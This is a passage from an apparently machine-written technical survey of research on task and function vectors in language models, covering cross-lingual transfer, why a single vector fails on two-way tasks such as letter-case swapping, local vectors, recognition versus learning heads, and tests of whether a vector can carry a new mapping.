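The source language makes very little difference. But the prompt already states the task and lists the possible emotions, so the vector may mostly convey how to answer, as with Nadaf's templates. To weaken the prompt, Xue and colleagues added irrelevant labels such as colours and nations. The English score without a vector then fell to 0.6, and the English vector raised it to 48.6. The vector can therefore direct the model towards emotions, but the emotion it names may depend on how it processes the sentence.

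Adding even a meaningless vector can raise a score slightly. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), adding the vector for the right language raised the average score by 4.9 points, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 1.4. Xue and colleagues' gains of 14 to 27 points are too large to be explained this way, but Laiyk and colleagues' changes in rank are harder to judge without a random-vector control.

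If "translate" and "into French" are separable parts of a task, it should be possible to find each one in the model. *Translation Heads* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for whole sentences, using one set of contrasting prompts to find heads that identify the target language and another to find heads that preserve the meaning. Laiyk and colleagues report two small sets of heads.

### Operation, operand and language in one circuit

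*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed separation. It examines how Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The sentence states the task without demonstrations, so this isn't in-context learning in the sense of the earlier experiments.

They first trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. It consists of 30 million features that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features influenced which others on each prompt, and tested this account by changing features in the original model.

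The traced computation has three parts. Early features on the word "small" represent its meaning as a size. At the last token, antonym features become active in the middle layers and lead to features for "large". Other features track the language of the sentence and determine whether the answer comes out as "large", "grand" or "大". Twenty of the 27 features in the parts that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual were active on all three prompts.

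They then changed each part and left the other two alone.

| Part | Features replaced | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym by synonym, at the last token | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | size by heat, on the word "small" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | one language by another, at the last token | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

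The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese. Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to recombination, because an operation from one language works with a word and an output language from another. Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors had also kept their effect between English and French, but nobody had edited the operation, the word and the output language of one computation.

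To replace the operation, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and set the synonym features to six times their activation in the source prompt, which they call an unnatural strength. The answer changed at about four times the source activation, and this threshold was fairly consistent across languages. A swap at normal strength apparently wouldn't have been enough, perhaps because the prompt still contained the request for an opposite and the model represented that request in features the researchers hadn't changed. The similar threshold suggests that the same mechanism was at work in all three languages, but doesn't show that the operation is cleanly separable at the strengths the model normally uses.

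Lindsey and colleagues also used only three prompts, all with the same meaning, plus one alternative operation and one alternative word. They say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they present the successes. The experiment therefore shows that such a separation can exist in a large commercial model, but it doesn't establish how common the separation is.

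Lindsey and colleagues can locate the signal for "opposite" and the features for its result, but they also can't identify the operation that turns one into the other. The antonym features lead to "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and the method can't trace such changes. Work on function vectors leaves the same step unexplained.

### What each transfer leaves unchanged

All of these transfers keep some of the original input or output.

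| Transfer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs to images | the query becomes a picture | the answers are the same English words |
| Demonstrations and instructions | how the prompt conveys the task | the queries and answers |
| French to other target languages | the language of the answer | the queries are single English words |
| Emotion detection | the language of the sentence | the task and the list of labels in the prompt |
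| Antonym circuit | the language of the query and answer | the meaning of the whole sentence |

The first row matters most for the country-to-capital task. A vector that only made all capitals more likely would help as much with a flag as with the word "France". This was also the task where Todd and colleagues recovered more than half of the accuracy from a vector's top 100 words.

However, a shared output vocabulary can't be the whole explanation for transfer between modalities. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) covers three models that generate both images and text, and eight concepts, including emotion and size. At the middle layers of one model, UniAR, vectors from the other modality had on average 84% of the native vectors' effect on images and 74% of their effect on text. In the other two models, image vectors steered images poorly, so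 the text vectors were compared against a weaker baseline. Emotion transferred best, and size and spatial relations transferred worst.

These vectors represent concepts, not tasks, so one can transfer between pictures and words without specifying a mapping from inputs to outputs. Vectors that represent something more like a procedure have had smaller effects. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), vectors extracted from text-only reasoning problems raised the average score on three image-and-text benchmarks from 66.6% to 68.3% in one model and from 67.8% to 69.0% in another.

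Shared concepts may also explain why the antonym operation works across languages. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations, and found the most overlap in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also describes representations shared across languages, and a small set of features in the final layers that researchers can change to switch the output language.

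If "small" and "petit" have already activated much the same features by the time the antonym features act, the operation that supposedly moved receives similar input in both languages, even though the model's own input has changed a lot. In that case, the early layers have removed most of the difference between the languages, and the late layers restore it. Measuring how much the two inputs still differ at the layer where the vector is inserted would help to show whether the task is portable or the input is just familiar, but none of these experiments relates that difference to how well the transfer works.

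## Tasks that a single vector does not carry

Transfer can fail even when the new query looks like the old ones, because some tasks don't seem to fit into one vector. One example is swapping the case of letters, as in the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Llama 7B scores 100% on this task with ten demonstrations, but only 55% with a task vector taken from them.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues predicted this failure in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). They conjecture that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration blended from all those in the original prompt. The 2026 version calls it a "representative" demonstration. If they are right, a single vector can't carry a task that no single example could convey.

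### Why one demonstration isn't enough

The argument uses a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Each input x is a list of numbers, and the answer is y = Wx, where W is a matrix that stays fixed within a prompt. Given n demonstrations, the best single layer of this kind predicts, up to a scaling factor,

ŷ = (1/n) [y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_n(x_n·x)]

Each demonstration contributes its answer, weighted by how well its input matches the query x. This is the same as multiplying the query by an estimated matrix:

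W′ = (1/n) (y₁x₁ᵀ + … + y_nx_nᵀ)

The matrix y₁x₁ᵀ has rank one because every column is a multiple of y₁. A sum of several such terms can have a higher rank, so with enough varied demonstrations W′ can approximate any W.

A task vector stores only a weighted sum of the inputs, x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + β_nx_n, and a sum of the answers with the same weights, ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + β_ny_n. When it is inserted into a prompt with no examples, it serves as the only demonstration. The estimated map from inputs to answers is then W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of ȳ.

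A two-by-two case shows what the blending loses. Let (1, 0) stand for lowercase and (0, 1) for uppercase, and let two demonstrations show the swap in each direction. With a semicolon between rows and the factor 1/n left out, the two estimates are:

- Demonstrations kept apart: [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]
- Demonstrations blended equally: [1 1; 1 1]

The first matrix swaps the two cases correctly. The second turns both inputs into (1, 1), an even mixture of lowercase and uppercase, because blending pairs every answer with every input, including lowercase with lowercase, which neither demonstration showed. Unequal weights a and b don't help, because they give [ab b²; a² ab], and a swap needs ab to be zero while a² and b² are not, which is impossible.

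Dong and colleagues prove more generally that a rank-one matrix can turn x into y and y back into x only if y = x or y = −x.

### Tasks that run in both directions

They tested the prediction by mixing ordinary tasks with their inverses. Each cell in this table gives Llama 7B's accuracy with ten demonstrations, then with the task vector.

| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
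| Lowercase and uppercase | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Present and -ing form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English and Spanish | 92% / 88% | 89% / 75% | 64% / 43% |
| Present and past | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |
| Antonyms | | | 83% / 73% |
| Copying a letter | | | 100% / 98% |

Letter case is the best evidence, because the model does the mixed task perfectly with demonstrations. With the vector, it can still find the right letter but confuses the two cases, as the blended matrix would. The present and past row is weaker evidence, since the model scores only 52% there even with all its examples.

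Dong and colleagues argue that the two exceptions also fit the proof, because copying is the case y = x and they treat antonyms as y = −x. But it's not obvious that a language model represents "sad" as the negative of "happy". A simpler explanation is that the model already has a procedure for opposites that works in both directions, so the vector only has to select it. Swapping letter case is a rarer request, and the model may have no such procedure for it.

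Taken literally, the rank-one limit also rules out tasks that a single vector can carry. If every prediction were a multiple of ȳ, "a" and "b" would get the same answer, yet the one-way vector capitalises letters with 91% accuracy. The real model presumably gets the letter from the query, so the vector only has to specify the change that all the pairs share. A two-way task has no shared change, so it would still fail, but this explanation is less rigorous than the proof.

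Another possible cause is that the vector comes from the state after a single query, which in a mixed prompt belongs to only one direction. If the state after "D →" already encodes "write lowercase", the vector will work for about half of new queries, whatever the rank. Splitting the scores by the direction of the original query would distinguish these explanations.

Comparing a vector to a single demonstration is only partly accurate, because the vector often performs much better. In the simplified transformer, the two perform about equally well. In Llama 13B, a vector from ten demonstrations scores 85% on word-form tasks such as tenses and plurals, where one ordinary demonstration scores 56%. On factual tasks the two score about the same, at 69% and 70%.

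If one vector is too few to carry a task, using several should raise accuracy. Dong and colleagues took prompts with up to four demonstrations and replaced the state at every arrow with a vector, each taken from a different prompt. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with five. The extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 points in every two-way comparison, about as much as accuracy varied between runs, and slightly lowered most translation scores. These results are only weak evidence that rank is the main obstacle, though the demonstrations in the prompt had already supplied some of what a single vector lacks.

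### Counting, and answers with several parts

Simple counting tasks, which are less artificial than two-way tasks, also transfer poorly through a single vector. Li and colleagues tested 14 short tasks on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On 12 of them, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better, roughly in step with the model's ordinary accuracy. The other two tasks were to count the colours or the fruits among three words. With 32 demonstrations, vectors for these tasks recovered less than half of the ordinary accuracy at every model size, and the Qwen3 models had trouble with the same two tasks. Even this result may overstate how well the vectors carry counting, since a count over three words has only four possible values and some guesses will be right.

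The models did count better with more examples, so they learned something that the vector didn't carry. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate results spread over several layers, and that overwriting a middle layer may erase some of them. Function vectors don't overwrite the existing state, but they didn't solve the problem either.

The state's original position also matters. Decoders can identify the task throughout the prompt, but mostly only the state from the colon before the answer restores it. The destination is part of the reason, because the researchers inserted each state at the same kind of token it came from. The state from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when they inserted it at the final colon instead.

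A single vector can also fail to carry a task through a longer answer. In some prompts the task was to give the antonyms of three words in a row, and in others it was to apply a different operation to each word. The vector's influence often faded as the answer went on, and in the mixed prompts it usually covered only the first operation. States that could restart the later operations appeared at the commas before the corresponding answers, but inserting those states alone didn't restore the whole task either. The model seems to prepare each step shortly before it's needed, so a state saved at the start of the answer would miss most of what comes later.

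### Three thousand tasks

Most of these studies use a few dozen tasks with one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) assembled 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They had two large Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each task, then took task vectors from Llama 3 8B after seven demonstrations. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model gave each response separate scores from 0 to 10 for format and correctness.

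Vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32, but even there the average correctness score was below 3. Scores on classification and conversion tasks improved clearly at the middle layers, while scores on editing and description tasks hardly changed at any layer.

| Instruction and input | With task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the topic: World Cup football results | Sports | Sports |
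| Make it an imperative: It's crucial to save water. | Save water. | Save water. |
| Categorise by type: Banana, Pen, Shark | the three words repeated in different orders | Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal |
| Label the parts of speech: We love to travel in the summer. | the sentence repeated | each word with a label |

The tasks that failed need a separate decision for each item, whereas the classification needs only one. This difference doesn't fully explain the results, because the imperative is a short sentence and the vector also translated a full sentence into French. Answers consistently scored higher on format than on correctness, so a vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not enough to get it right.

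Tikhonov and colleagues consider two explanations for the failures. The vector might contain everything the task requires but be obscured by noise, or some of the information might be elsewhere. They tested this with a task that has known parts, converting a description of a car into a record such as {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}. They compared inserting one vector before the record with inserting a series of states, each taken from a token in the last demonstration's record and inserted when the model reached the matching token. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

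| Next token | No vector | One vector | State from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| the car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| the word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| the car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| the word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| the car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for fixed words are weak evidence, because "color" also comes next in the demonstration and the inserted state may contain that word. The values, however, can differ between the demonstration and the new input. If the demonstration's car is green and the new one is red, a state that makes "red" more likely must carry something like "fill in the colour here". In the one case that the paper shows token by token, only one of the states at the three colons, the one after "color", produced the right colour.

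So the model has usable signals for the parts of this task, and they arise where each part begins, as they did at the commas in Li and colleagues' work. This favours the second explanation. The state before the record may still contain a weak plan for the whole task that the later layers can't use without the demonstrations. The evidence comes from only one model and one kind of record.

### One vector for each demonstration

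A task can also be spread over the demonstrations. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the state at each demonstration's answer token a local task vector and the usual state at the last token a global one. They compare knowledge tasks, such as country to capital, with categorisation tasks whose rule the model must infer from several examples. In one categorisation task, strings of up to five characters get the label 0 and longer ones get 1, as in "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is".

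An average of the demonstrations keeps the relation in the capitals task, because every demonstration shows the same one, but it can lose the boundary in the string-length task, where each demonstration is one point on a scale. Suppose one prompt labels strings of 2 and 5 characters as 0 and strings of 6 and 9 as 1, while another labels strings of 3 and 4 characters as 0 and strings of 5 and 10 as 1. The average lengths are 3.5 for label 0 and 7.5 for label 1 in both prompts, but a five-character string gets 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

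An erasure experiment fits this account. When the researchers blanked the states at the answer tokens, accuracy on capitals dropped only after they had blanked all of them, while accuracy on string lengths fell gradually with each state they blanked.

They then inserted the global vector into a bare query, as in the original patching method. They inserted the local vectors into a prompt with the same number of other demonstrations, whose answers were random. These results are for LLaMA 7B.

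| Task | Demonstrations | Global | Global, averaged over prompts | Local | Local, averaged over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple strings, 0 or 1 | 79% | 49% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Random strings, 0 or 1 | 80% | 55% | 56% | 65% | 39% |
| Pairs of numbers, 0 or 1 | 67% | 53% | 49% | 55% | 43% |
| Country to capital | 86% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 0% |
| Antonyms | 86% | 75% | 79% | 81% | 0% |
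| Person to religion | 87% | 49% | 71% | 80% | 0% |

Guessing between 0 and 1 would score 50%, so the local vectors close about half of the gap on strings and less than a third on pairs of numbers. Their lead over global vectors may also come partly from the prompt layout. The prompts that received local vectors still contained zeros and ones, while with the global vector the model often failed to answer 0 or 1. Inserting the global vector into the same prompts would be a fairer comparison.

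The last column doesn't fit the explanation. Averaging the local vectors within a prompt ruins all the knowledge tasks and leaves simple strings untouched, when it should be harmless for capitals and damaging for string lengths. The damage seems to come from mixing the positions within a prompt, not from blending different answers such as "Beijing" and "Tokyo". Averaging the local vectors at each position over many prompts should blend answers too, yet it raised accuracy from 80% to 83% on capitals and from 80% to 92% on religions. The pattern also varies between models. In Vicuna 7B, the averaged global vector scored 80% on pairs of numbers, well above both the local vectors and the demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works consistently.

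Moving a task with local vectors requires one vector per demonstration, so sixteen demonstrations require sixteen vectors. This is closer to moving the demonstrations themselves than to moving a compact description of the task.

A single vector can still be enough for many tasks, since the function vectors that Wang and colleagues examined are close to weighted sums over the demonstrations. The demonstrations also influence one another before the heads combine them, which could change how much attention each demonstration receives or what information the heads copy from it.

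To measure the attention and content routes separately, they ran the model once with attention between demonstrations and once without, then combined the attention patterns from each run with the copied content from the other. Suppose the four resulting accuracies are 50% with neither route active, 70% with attention only, 55% with content only and 80% with both. The attention route adds 20 points alone and 25 when the content route is also active, an average of 22.5. The content route adds 5 points alone and 10 when the attention route is also active, an average of 7.5. The two averages sum to the full gain of 30 points.

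In the real models, the attention route usually contributed more and helped more consistently than the content route, which was sometimes harmful. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, three of ten demonstrations showed unambiguously that the task was the past tense, and interaction between the demonstrations raised those three demonstrations' share of the attention from 32% to 61%.

This agrees with Dong and colleagues that the vector is roughly a weighted sum, but the weights are determined differently. In the linear model, a demonstration gets more weight when its input resembles the query. The heads in Gemma give more weight to demonstrations that identify the task. In most of the ambiguous tasks, the weights depended mainly on the other demonstrations, not on the query. Tasks about capital letters were an exception, so the vector isn't fully independent of the query in those tasks.

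A weighted vote of this kind is well suited to deciding which known task a prompt demonstrates. It is less suited to locating a boundary between string lengths, which requires comparing the examples with each other. Wang and colleagues tested only simple word mappings.

### A failed extraction and a missing module

In all of these failures, researchers took the vectors from a model's own states, mostly at one token and one layer, so a better vector might exist. Yang, Cho and colleagues instead trained vectors by gradient descent. When added at early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these matched or exceeded ordinary in-context learning. The trained vectors also worked at the fourth token of the prompt, whereas extracted vectors are sensitive to position. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that the later layers couldn't run the task from a single vector.

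GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, is an extreme case. In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) found that extracted vectors scored at most 10% on nine one-way tasks (eight word-form tasks and antonyms). Vectors trained on other word pairs scored between 42% and 82%. Jhingran also trained a small network to compute a separate update for each query from the query's state and a summary of ten demonstrations. This network beat the fixed vectors on seven of the nine tasks.

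| Task (GPT-2 Large) | Demonstrations | Trained vector | Update computed for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to -ing form | 82% | 57% | 83% |
| Past to present | 18% | 62% | 89% |
| Antonyms | 70% | 42% | 30% |

Training a vector doesn't settle the question either. In the second row, the trained vector scores far higher than the demonstrations do, so it can't be a copy of something the model worked out from them. Its score shows that the later layers can use such a vector, but not that the model builds one while reading a prompt.

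Jhingran concludes from the low antonym scores that arbitrary word pairs can't be condensed in this way, while productive rules such as adding "-ing" can. This is hard to reconcile with the antonym vectors that work in larger models, including Dong and colleagues' 73% on Llama 7B. The difference may come from GPT-2 or from the training. The query-dependent network also failed completely on tasks left out of its training, so the summary of the demonstrations seems only to have indicated which training task to run.

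The most useful missing test is to train a vector on letter-case swapping or counting, neither of which is among the seven short-answer tasks that Yang, Cho and colleagues used. If a trained vector worked for letter-case swapping, the limit would lie in how models form these vectors or how researchers extract them. If it failed in a model that does the task perfectly from demonstrations, that would be better evidence that one vector is not enough, though several might be.

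## Recognising a known task and carrying a new mapping

An antonym vector only has to select a procedure that the model's weights already encode. If someone draws digits at random for a new prompt, such as "clean → 7, big → 2, hot → 4", the weights don't already encode the mapping. A vector that made the model answer "clean" with "7" without these demonstrations would have to contain the pairing itself.

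Most of the successful transfers so far used tasks like antonyms, capitals and translation, which involve little that is new to the model. These results are what one would expect if vectors only select a task the model already knows, but they don't rule out vectors that carry a new mapping.

### Replacing the labels

A few months before the first papers on task vectors, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished two ways demonstrations can help a model. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and answers it sees, then relies on its training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the input-answer pairs.

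They tested the two on 16 classification datasets, covering sentiment, toxicity, topic and whether one sentence follows from another, with three kinds of prompt.

| Labels in the prompt | Possible demonstration | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | a great film → positive | recognition and learning |
| Random | a great film → negative | recognition only |
| Abstract | a great film → 1 | learning |

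The abstract prompts also left out any wording that hinted at the task. The numbers were randomly reassigned to classes for each prompt, because models already tend to associate "0" with "negative".

With random labels and eight demonstrations, models with only 350 million parameters beat guessing by 5 to 10 points, and larger models or more demonstrations helped little. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, OPT 66B and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did about as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

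So large models can learn something that exists only in the prompt, but in this experiment they learn very little. Once the model detects that the reviews differ in sentiment, which it can already classify, the only new information is the single bit specifying which number means "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their task learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to concepts from training.

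*ICL CIPHERS* (2025) makes more of the mapping new by replacing words according to a random substitution. It compares a one-to-one substitution, which the model could in principle undo, with one that isn't one-to-one. Models did better with the one-to-one substitution, which is evidence that they partly deciphered a code they can't have memorised. But the paper measures accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt, which doesn't show that the model stores the code in a vector.

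### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models in which they competed more were worse at in-context learning. If the abilities are separate, they may also depend on different parts of the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for those parts among the attention heads of six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

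One method uses the output matrix, which has one vector for each word. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" span a plane. An attention head's recognition score is the length of its output's projection onto that plane. Its learning score is the amount by which the head favours the correct label over the wrong ones, divided by the recognition score.

Suppose that "positive" is (1, 0, 0), "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the review is positive. A head with output (3, 3, 1) raises both labels equally, so its recognition score is 4.2 and its learning score is 0. A head with output (1, −1, 5) has a recognition score of 1.4 and a learning score of 1.4, which is the highest learning score possible in this example.

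The researchers then removed the top 3% of each kind of head, using seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that matched one of the prompt's labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10% while accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model still mostly answered with one of the prompt's labels but chose the wrong one more often.

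This is good evidence that the two kinds of head do different things. It's less clear that the learning heads store a new mapping. They attend mainly to the query, not to the labels in the demonstrations, so they may mostly supply the query's sentiment. When the researchers replaced "negative" and "positive" with "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect. Those heads apparently promote the original label words, so something else must have made the model answer with a digit.

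Steering experiments gave similar results. For classification, a vector built from recognition heads raised zero-shot accuracy to about the level of ordinary in-context learning, while one built from learning heads helped much less. The recognition-head vector evidently only has to select an ability the model already has. The model can judge the review by itself, so the vector needs to encode little more than "answer positive or negative". When the task was instead to write a short film review with a given sentiment, a language model rated the results of the learning-head vector higher. But models can write positive reviews without learning anything new, so this doesn't show that the vector contained a mapping.

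### Moving a category and moving a pairing

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, tried to move schemas and bindings separately. A schema is the type of task, such as "name to sport", and a binding is one specific pair, such as "Tim → basketball". The study covers nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters. Eight are transformers, including two Llama 2 models, and the ninth is Mamba, which has no attention heads.

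To move a schema, Kim ran a model on four demonstrations that pair names with foods and saved the output of a late feed-forward layer at the last token. Putting that output into a run that pairs names with sports raised the total probability of 50 food words in every trial.

To move a binding, Kim used two prompts, one in which Tim plays basketball and one in which he plays tennis. In OPT 1.3B, Kim replaced the whole residual stream at the last token of the tennis prompt, after layer 22 of 24, with the state from the basketball prompt. This made "basketball" the top answer in 62% of cases.

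Kim concludes that schema and binding are separable mechanisms, and that schemas transfer more reliably. The percentages aren't comparable, because the two tests define success differently. Any rise in the probability of food counts towards the 100%, but a result counts towards the 62% only if one exact word comes first.

A bigger problem is that both results could come from moving only an answer. The binding test uses the same query, "Tim", in both prompts, and it saves the state just before the output, when the model has probably already settled on "basketball". Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to rule this out. The schema test has a similar weakness, because a patch that carried only "pizza" would also raise the total for food words.

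The two patches also act on overlapping pathways. The residual stream includes the outputs of the earlier feed-forward layers, so the second patch replaces much of the same information as the first. Kim claims a double dissociation, but that would require one patch that changes the category without changing the pairing, and another that does the reverse.

Sample size is a smaller worry. The main schema comparison used 100 trials per model. In the eight transformers, patches from another sports prompt kept on average 114% of the demonstrations' effect, compared with 1% for patches from a different category. An analysis of the binding results used 200 trials, so the standard error on the 62% figure would be about three percentage points if the trials were independent. But the breakdown of failures is based on only 11 errors among 24 samples from one model.

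The paper is also a single-author preprint, and it contradicts itself: one table gives 83.3% binding success when the model already favoured the answer and 41.7% when it didn't, but a later passage swaps the two figures. Its finding that late feed-forward layers carry information about what kind of word comes next is the most likely to be right, because the gap between 114% and 1% is so large. That would fit with Todd and colleagues, who found that function vectors often encode the set of possible answers. The 62% is very weak evidence about whether a new pairing can be moved.

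### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

A sparse autoencoder gives a closer view of what a task vector is made of. It rebuilds a model's internal state x from a short list of active features:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line turns the state into a long list of feature activations, most of which σ sets to zero. The second line adds up one direction for each active feature to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training rewards a close match and penalises using many features. A researcher can add one feature's direction to the residual stream to see its effect.

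Kharlapenko and colleagues first passed task vectors through an autoencoder directly, which worked badly. An average over many prompts is unlike the individual states that the autoencoder was trained on, and the result contained many irrelevant features and steered less well. They therefore started from this decomposition and adjusted the feature weights θ by gradient descent to minimise

L = (loss on zero-shot prompts with the rebuilt vector added) + λ‖θ‖₁

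where the last term penalises the total size of the weights and so removes features that don't help. This cut the number of active features by 50 to 80% and kept the original vector's effect. In Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers, the rebuilt vectors matched the originals up to about layer 14.

Two groups of features turned out to matter, and they are active at different places in the prompt.

| Kind of feature | Where it is active | Share of its activation there | Layer used for steering |
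|---|---|---|---|
| Task detection | the answers in the demonstrations | 97% | 11 |
| Task execution | the arrows, just before an answer | 90% | 12 |

In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a detection feature would respond to "cold" and "small", which complete antonym pairs. Removing the detection features made the matching execution features less active, even when the researchers held the attention patterns fixed. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, matching people to professions and turning verbs into their -ing form.

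A single execution feature could partly replace a full task vector. Most of these features improved one task and did not affect unrelated ones, though the translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another to specify the language. These results measure the model's loss on the correct answer, not how often it gave that answer.

The study also provides some of the better evidence on whether tasks are isolated from one another. The researchers removed the features that mattered most for one task until most of the benefit of its circuit was gone, and performance on other tasks fell little unless they were closely related. Todd and colleagues' ten heads, by contrast, serve every task. However, the researchers tested the features only against other short tasks of the same kind, and they had to remove several hundred features to eliminate most of the circuit's benefit.

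These findings favour the view that the model selects a task it already knows rather than building a new mapping from the prompt. The autoencoder learned its features from general text, where the antonym feature is also active. If a task vector is roughly a sum of such features, the model had its parts before it received the prompt. But the method would probably give this result even if the model had built a new mapping, because an autoencoder can describe a vector only with the features it has. The new mapping might be in the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

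### What would show that a vector contains a mapping

A convincing test of whether a vector carries a new mapping needs a rule chosen at random after training, a prompt with no demonstrations to receive the vector, and queries that weren't in the demonstrations used to produce it. A list of random pairs can't meet the last condition because it doesn't determine the answer for a new word, so the rule has to be arbitrary but still apply to new inputs.

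One way to test whether a vector can carry a new mapping is to assign a random digit to every colour and animal. The demonstrations might be "red dog → 47, blue cat → 83", which makes "red cat" 43. A researcher would save the vector while the model processes "blue dog" and insert it into the bare prompt "red cat →". If the model answered 43, and gave different numbers with vectors from other random assignments, this would show that the vector carried the digits. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned the rule but not been able to fit it into one vector, as seems to happen with two-way tasks.

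Apparently no one has published a test of this kind in a large pretrained language model. The nearest is *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025), which studies addition that is always off by one, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the answer is 7. Such examples are presumably rare in training data. Gemma 2 9B gets 86% of these problems right when the prompt contains 16 examples.

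Six attention heads were responsible for adding the extra 1 in the off-by-one task. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition prompts, accuracy on the task fell to zero and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed very little.

They then added outputs from the six heads, and three weaker ones, to prompts with no off-by-one examples, such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete with 3. This shifted the scores towards 4. Each head had a different effect. One promoted the next number up, one promoted all larger digits, and another suppressed the number in the query.

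This meets two of the conditions, since the receiving prompt doesn't demonstrate the rule and the researchers tried every digit. But the rule isn't arbitrary. Language models can already add one, so the heads may only select that operation and apply it where it doesn't usually belong. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism when the sum was off by other amounts and in a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, but these are also familiar operations. Replacing "+1" with a randomly drawn table would come much closer to testing whether the heads can carry a new mapping.

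In Llama 2 7B, the heads for the off-by-one rule are in layers 29 to 31, whereas Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads are all before layer 20. A function vector built from those earlier heads would leave out the off-by-one rule.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used stricter controls on an easier question. Qwen 2.5 7B was instructed to find the next or the previous item among the integers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. Shan subtracted the model's state for "next" at the number 3 from its state for "previous" at 3, then added the difference to the state for "next" at the letter i. This should change the answer from j to h. The letter i does not correspond to 3, so the difference can't work just by carrying over the answer for 3.

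Of 36 combinations of wording, domain and operation fixed in advance, one passed both rounds of testing after correction for the number of combinations. The model did the underlying tasks well enough to be tested on only 12 combinations in the first round and six in the second, so the result is better than one in 36 suggests. However, the prompts state the operations, and the model already knows them. Shan also computed a separate difference for every input, so no single vector represented "previous".

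A model can also build a new structure internally without being able to use it. *ICLR* (2025) describes prompts that place familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" on an invented grid. With enough context, the model's representations of the words suddenly rearrange to match the grid. According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), open models have trouble applying such new meanings even when their internal states encode them. Finding a new mapping in a model's internal state would therefore not show that the model can use it, so the transfer test would still be needed.

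The positive evidence comes from small transformers trained for the purpose. In the linear task of Yang, Lin and colleagues, every prompt has freshly drawn weights. With an inserted vector, the model can answer new inputs without demonstrations, far better than chance though a bit worse than with them. Transformers can therefore form vectors that contain a mapping. In large language models, the closest result may be from Zheng and colleagues' string-length task, where the model had to infer the cut-off from the prompt. A single vector from one prompt did no better than guessing.

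## Combining tasks and keeping them in a library

A vector that only selects a known task could still be a useful module if researchers could combine it with others. With ten ways of picking a word from a list and ten ways of changing it, twenty parts would cover a hundred tasks. Lindsey and colleagues came close to this by editing the operation, the word and the language within one computation. Todd and colleagues had earlier tried something simpler, which was to add and subtract whole function vectors. (Similar arithmetic on weight differences comes in a later section.)

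### Last capital from first capital

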